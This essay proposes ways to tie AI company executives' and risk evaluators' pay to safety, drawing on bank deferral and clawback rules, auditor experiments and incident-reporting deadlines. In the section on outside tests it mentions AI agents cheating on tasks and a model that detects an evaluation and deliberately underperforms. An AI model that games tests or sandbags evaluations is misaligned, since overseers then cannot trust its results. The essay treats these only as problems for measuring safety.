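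### Paying risk evaluators in cash

Adam Scholl (2024), in *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, criticized how AI companies pay the staff who judge whether a model is safe to release. Like nearly all employees at these companies, they receive much of their pay in shares, which would probably lose value if the company stopped releasing models. Scholl proposed paying them in cash instead.

If an evaluator holds $2 million in shares and a warning that delays a model would lower the share price by 5%, giving the warning would cost the evaluator $100,000. An evaluator paid the same amount in cash would lose nothing directly.

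Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave what he called the strongest objection he knew of to paying evaluators in cash rather than shares. If evaluators own shares, a warning costs them money, so colleagues have more reason to believe it. Evaluators paid on the same terms as everyone else also look like ordinary colleagues rather than members of a rival "AI safety" tribe, and the company may respect a costly decision more when it comes from one of its own. Greenblatt said the case for shares would be good if evaluators were incorruptible altruists, but he still favoured cash because of how AI companies actually work.

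One reply in the discussion was that the company should act on the estimate of risk, ideally under rules set beforehand, regardless of what the estimate cost the person who made it. That is right as an ideal, but Greenblatt answered that nobody should expect such a system to work properly at present. Even then, the costly signal has an obvious defect, because it makes the warnings that do come more believable by keeping some evaluators quiet.

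Cost is a weak objection to paying evaluators in cash instead of shares. A commenter estimated that the large AI companies paid mid-level engineers $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in shares. By that estimate, replacing the shares with cash would cost nearly $600 million a year for 1,000 people, but only about $28 million for 50 evaluators.

Other commenters proposed less conventional schemes. One would pay evaluators nothing until events proved them right and then award them a huge prize, which would exclude anyone who needs a salary. Another, "windfall equity", would pay out only if AI safely brought the world enormous benefits. This would give staff a reason to want safety as well as success, but someone would have to decide when the benefits were large enough to trigger the payout.

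Paying evaluators in cash is the most practical proposal for AI companies so far, but it addresses only part of the problem. Evaluators may still own shares from earlier years, and they depend on their managers for promotion. More importantly, the executive who receives a warning usually owns far more shares than the evaluator who gives it.

### Disclosed incidents

The simplest measure for an executive would be the number of serious incidents that the company's AI causes. But the company largely controls how many of these become public, because outsiders often can't tell that an AI system was involved. OpenAI, for example, published its own account of the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. If executives lost money for every published incident, they would have an incentive to publish fewer, the same incentive that led Edison's staff to hide injuries.

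Paying executives for prompt incident reports would be safer than paying them for fewer incidents. Under the EU code, a company has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. A board could reward executives for meeting every deadline and leave the number of incidents out of the formula. But each deadline runs from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, so executives could gain time by limiting investigations.

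A board could deal with this by deducting pay only for incidents that someone outside the company discovers first. Executives would lose nothing if their staff found and reported a problem, but a failed cover-up would cost them a lot. This would still require better public information than exists now. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) says California still has to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious AI incidents.

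### Adherence to the company's safety framework

Many AI developers publish a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. An executive's bonus could depend on whether the company kept the promises in its framework. But Ziosi and colleagues explain that California's law on advanced AI lets companies design these practices themselves. The executives who would earn the bonus therefore control both the promises and much of the evidence about whether the company kept them.

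The easiest way to game the measure is to promise less. A company could raise the level of danger at which it must act, or replace "we will not release" with "we will consider". It could also write exceptions into its commitments. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such a clause may be justified, but executives could use it to weaken the safeguards and still earn full marks for adherence.

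To limit this, the board could judge executives against the version of the framework in force on the first day of the year, and count every later exception as a failure unless an outside reviewer had approved it beforehand. Executives might then write a vaguer framework for the following year. Measuring adherence is less useful when the framework is weak, so it works best where a regulator or an industry body sets the minimum content.

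### Outside auditors' findings

The companies that signed the White House accord are to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the dates they set for control standards and board reviews fall in the following January. The companies will therefore hire auditors before they have agreed on the standards. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding".

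An auditor's findings should be harder to manipulate than a company's own figures, but the company chooses and pays the auditor and can replace it the next year. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment on this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. The experiment compared the usual arrangement with one in which auditors were randomly assigned to plants, paid from a central fund and subject to random checks. Auditors under the usual arrangement tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually higher. Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants then polluted less.

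The accord's auditors will resemble the first group unless the companies give up control over their hiring and fees. They will also have less to measure than the auditors had in Gujarat, where everyone agreed on what counted as a gram of soot. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out in a critique of OpenAI's policy proposals that most of the measurement methods, thresholds and assessor institutions such a system needs did not exist yet.

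A board that uses audits should avoid rewarding executives for a small number of findings, because they would then want an auditor who finds little and would give that auditor as little access as possible. Paying executives to fix confirmed problems by a set date, much as the Baker Panel proposed for BP's refineries, would make a thorough auditor less of a threat to their pay.

### Outside test results

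A board could also tie pay to the results of outside tests, such as the security startup Gray Swan's measurements of how often AI agents cheat on tasks. An outside organisation controls these results, which is a large advantage over the measures discussed so far. They also vary much less by chance than a count of accidents, because a tester can repeat the scenarios many times.

The company can still try to influence which result counts. If its best model cheats in 8% of runs and a cheaper one in 60%, executives would want the pay committee to use the 8% figure. A fairer figure would average across every model the company offers, weighted by usage.

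Developers could also train a model on the published scenarios, or on close imitations, until it behaved well in those and nowhere else. A capable model may recognise a test without anyone intending it to. The EU code's definition of deception includes this, giving the example of a model that detects an evaluation and deliberately underperforms. A tester can reduce both problems by keeping the scenarios secret and replacing them often. It should also avoid selling other services to the companies it grades.

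Even an accurate score covers only what the scenarios test. An agent that never cheats on a coding task could still help someone attack a power grid, so a low cheating rate has some of the same limits as a low injury rate on an oil rig.

### Spending on safety research

A board could also pay executives for spending enough on safety research. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) similarly suggested that companies agree to commit a set percentage of profits or research hours to safety. A percentage of profits would be a poor choice, since a company that makes a loss would owe nothing. Research hours or computing power would be better.

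The company controls this number almost completely, because it decides what counts as safety. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed a tax credit for safety research and listed eight qualifying areas, including data privacy and protection against hackers. All eight may deserve funding, but an executive could meet a target based on that list by relabelling ordinary security work, without funding any experiments on whether the company can control its models.

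OpenAI's history shows another way a definition can weaken a promise, intentionally or not. In 2023 it promised a new safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. If a company's computing power doubles every year, that share falls to 2.5% of the total after three years. The team lasted less than three years. One of its leaders resigned in 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", in a post that ARI (2025) quotes.

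A minimum for safety spending is still useful because a safety team can't do much without computing power, even though an executive can waste the budget. An outside accountant could check what share of computing power goes to named projects, though only a specialist could tell whether the projects were any good.

### Why a bonus for avoiding disaster barely works

All these measures stand in for what matters most, which is whether the company causes a disaster. Disasters are rare even under bad management, so paying executives when none happens, instead of using these measures, would usually reward bad managers too.

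If the chance of a disaster is p each year, and the years are independent, the chance of getting through n years without one is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the risk of disaster is 1% a year under a careful chief executive and 2% under a careless one. Over a four-year term, the careful one avoids disaster 96% of the time and the careless one 92%.

| Years | No disaster at 1% risk | No disaster at 2% risk | Difference | Penalty needed to outweigh a $1 gain |
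|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 98.0% | 1.0 point | $100 |
| 4 | 96.1% | 92.2% | 3.8 points | $26 |
| 7 | 93.2% | 86.8% | 6.4 points | $16 |
| 10 | 90.4% | 81.7% | 8.7 points | $11 |

A $10 million bonus for four years without a disaster is therefore worth $9.61 million on average to the careful executive and $9.22 million to the careless one. Doubling the risk of catastrophe costs the executive less than $100,000 a year. If rushing a release earned the executive an extra $10 million in shares, the bonus would have to be about $260 million to offset that gain.

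The board also learns almost nothing from a clean record. If it initially thought its chief executive was equally likely to be careful or careless, four years without a disaster would raise its estimate that the executive is careful from 50% to 51%. Reaching 95% would take about 290 years without a disaster.

The table suggests two partial remedies: putting much more money at stake and waiting longer to pay it. But the later rows assume that the extra risk lasts for the whole period. If a careless executive leaves after four years and the successor immediately removes the danger, a ten-year wait adds nothing. A longer wait helps only when a decision's consequences arrive late, as with the 737 MAX, which entered service more than a year before its first crash, or when investigators need years to find out who knew what.

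### How British banks hold pay back

Before the financial crisis of 2008, bankers could collect large bonuses for loans and trades that ruined their banks a few years later. British regulators responded by making banks hold back part of each large bonus for some years (deferral). They also required banks to have powers like BP's to cancel pay not yet handed over (malus) and reclaim pay already received (clawback).

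| From | Main rule for senior bankers |
|---|---|
| 2011 | Banks defer at least 40% of a bonus, or 60% of a very large one, for three years or more |
| 2015 | Banks must be able to claw back bonuses for at least seven years after awarding them |
| 2016 | Deferral for senior managers lasts at least seven years, and clawback can extend to ten during an investigation |
| October 2025 | Deferral for senior managers falls to four years |

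The 2025 change also let banks start paying after one year instead of three. Suppose a bank holds back £600,000 of a senior manager's bonus and pays it out in equal yearly parts, as early as the rules allow. After the third year's payment, £480,000 would still be unpaid under the 2016 rules, but only £150,000 under the new ones. If a scandal broke in the fifth year, the bank could still cancel part of the bonus under the old rules, but under the new ones it would have to ask for the money back. The regulators wanted to make Britain more attractive to banks, whose staff faced shorter waits in other countries.

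Withholding a deferred bonus is much easier than recovering one from a banker who has spent it or moved abroad. An AI company that copied these rules should therefore rely mainly on deferral and use clawback as a backup.

The British rules also let banks use malus and clawback after a material failure of risk management, not only after misconduct. A similar trigger would suit AI. A company's board could cancel pay when executives release a model without the tests they had promised, even if nobody was harmed. Much of the arithmetic above would then no longer apply, because skipped tests are far more common than disasters.

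### Whether the bank rules worked

Nobody has shown that these rules made British banks safer. In the same years, regulators also raised banks' capital requirements and supervised them more strictly, so the effect of the pay rules is hard to isolate. Other kinds of study provide some evidence.

In a laboratory experiment for the Bank of England, Harris, Mercieca and colleagues (2018) gave people investment choices under different bonus schemes. Participants took less risk when they could lose a bonus after bad results. The effect weakened when the bonus also depended on reaching a performance target. The same could happen at AI companies, whose executives often have demanding growth targets.

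Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp's theoretical paper *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (2022) finds that moderate deferral of pay can make managers take more care with risk, but very strict deferral has the opposite effect. Managers value pay less the longer they must wait for it, so a strict rule can make it expensive for a bank to reward care. Because banks still choose the rest of the contract, a bank may respond by rewarding care less.

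Clawback rules can also push executives towards bad behaviour that the rules don't cover. Many American companies adopted clawbacks that applied if they had to correct their accounts. Chan, Chen and colleagues found in 2015 that these companies manipulated their accounting less, but did more to boost their profits in ways that wouldn't require a correction, such as cutting research spending. An AI company with a clawback for reported incidents should expect a similar response.

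Boards have also used their powers timidly. In 2012 Lloyds Banking Group took back about £1.5 million in bonuses from 13 current and former executives over the mis-selling of payment protection insurance. It had set aside £3.2 billion, roughly 2,000 times as much, to compensate customers.

### Debt-like pay

Paying executives in shares encourages them to gamble, because shares can multiply in value but can't fall below zero. A lender to the same company gains nothing extra if it does well and loses money if it fails. Some economists therefore want companies to pay executives partly in something like debt, such as a fixed sum due in ten years that the executives lose if the company collapses.

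A hypothetical AI company will be worth $100 billion if it finishes its safety tests before releasing its model. If it releases the model now, there is a 90% chance that it will be worth $150 billion and a 10% chance that a disaster will make it worthless. Its chief executive has $50 million in shares and a fixed claim of $10 million.

| | Wait | Release now (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the shares | $50 million | $67.5 million |
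| Value of the fixed claim | $10 million | $9 million |
| Total | $60 million | $76.5 million |

The executive gains $16.5 million on average by gambling. The fixed claim would have to exceed $175 million, or 3.5 times the value of the shares, to make waiting the better choice. A small amount of debt-like pay would therefore do little to change the executive's decision.

Evidence from banks gives the idea some support. Bennett, Güntay and Unal (2015) found that banks whose chief executives held more debt-like pay, such as pensions, relative to shares before the 2008 crisis had a lower risk of default and performed better during it. The pay may not be the cause, since cautious banks may have attracted cautious executives who preferred such pay. Credit Suisse is a discouraging example. It paid some bonuses in a form that staff would lose if certain bondholders lost their money, but the bank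 still got into trouble, and staff lost those bonuses in 2023 when its rival UBS had to rescue it.

William Dudley, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, proposed a stronger version in 2014. Banks would hold back part of senior staff's pay for perhaps a decade, and if a regulator fined the bank, some of the fine would come out of that pool. The clear advantage for AI is that executives would lose money even if the company stayed solvent, as Alphabet or Microsoft could after a terrible accident. An ordinary debt claim loses value only if the company goes bankrupt. Executives would also have a reason to watch one another, since one person's recklessness could cost all of them money.

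### Founders' shares are much larger than any bonus

One objection is that the heads of several AI companies are founders with shares worth billions, and some of them draw no bonus at all. Suppose a founder owns $10 billion in shares, and a rushed release would raise their value by 2%, or $200 million. If the release doubled the yearly risk of disaster from 1% to 2% over four years, a penalty for disaster would have to be about $5.2 billion to offset the gain, which is far more than any bonus.

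The heads of research, product and security help decide how fast an AI company moves, and the committee that sets their pay could tie it to safety. Founders also make these decisions, but only their shares are worth enough to influence them. A company could require founders to keep most of their shares for ten years and give some up after a defined failure.

Someone would have to make AI companies agree to tie pay to safety. Larry Page and Sergey Brin control 52% of the votes at Alphabet with less than 11% of the voting stock, according to the sponsors of a resolution in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. Mark Zuckerberg has similar control of Meta. Investors have the most bargaining power before they buy. Anthropic had issued a prospectus for its first public share sale by late September 2026, and a buyer could reasonably ask for safety-linked pay then,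 but after the purchase only a law could impose it.

### A disaster may leave nobody to collect from

Penalties imposed after a disaster also fail if the disaster is large enough. Trout considers a liability of $20 billion, near the limit of what insurers could cover. On 2025 figures, the largest technology companies could pay it, but several AI startups would probably go bankrupt. Victims would receive only part of what the company owed them, and the executives' shares would be worthless whether the damage was $20 billion or $2 trillion. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) compare AI with nuclear power, where an accident could cause more damage than any industry could compensate. And if AI killed most of humanity, as some experts fear it could, nobody would be imposing penalties on executives.

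The practical answer for a company that might go bankrupt is to keep executives' deferred pay in an outside trust and give victims first claim on any pay the executives forfeit. The money would cover only a tiny part of the harm, but the executives would certainly lose it.

One commenter on Scholl's post suggested going further and making AI companies' leaders personally liable, as some American bank owners were before the 1930s. There is good historical evidence that personal liability changes behaviour. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) compares New England bankers who married before and after new laws protected wives' property from their husbands' creditors. The laws covered only later marriages, and banks whose managers had the protection borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. Personal liability would probably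 make AI leaders more careful too, though it might also drive out cautious people and leave the job to those who underestimate the danger.

None of this helps with a catastrophe that leaves no one alive to sue. Pay can address that risk only if it depends on earlier events, such as failed tests, skipped reviews and near misses.

### Rivals set the pace

A chief executive who delays a model for safety may lose customers to a competitor. Trout doubts that money alone would overcome this pressure. He guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, because they see the AI race as far more important than the money. A safety bonus worth a few million dollars would presumably matter even less.

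*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how, on a Saturday in September 2026, Dario Amodei called for slower AI development and Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis agreed within hours. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If a board believed its chief executive, it could easily respond to Sacks by removing growth targets from the executive's next share award, but nobody has reported a board doing so.

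Reporting incidents on time, securing a model against theft and paying evaluators in cash barely slow a company in the AI race, so it could adopt these measures alone. For measures that delay releases, the best answer to concerns about competition is a rule that applies to every AI company. If all of them had to defer executives' pay for seven years, none would lose staff to a rival with easier terms.

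A common rule would not bind companies in other countries, however. Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows. Pay rules matter less than the pace of research, but Britain has already had the same problem with its banks. Nine years after introducing the seven-year wait, it cut the wait to four years.
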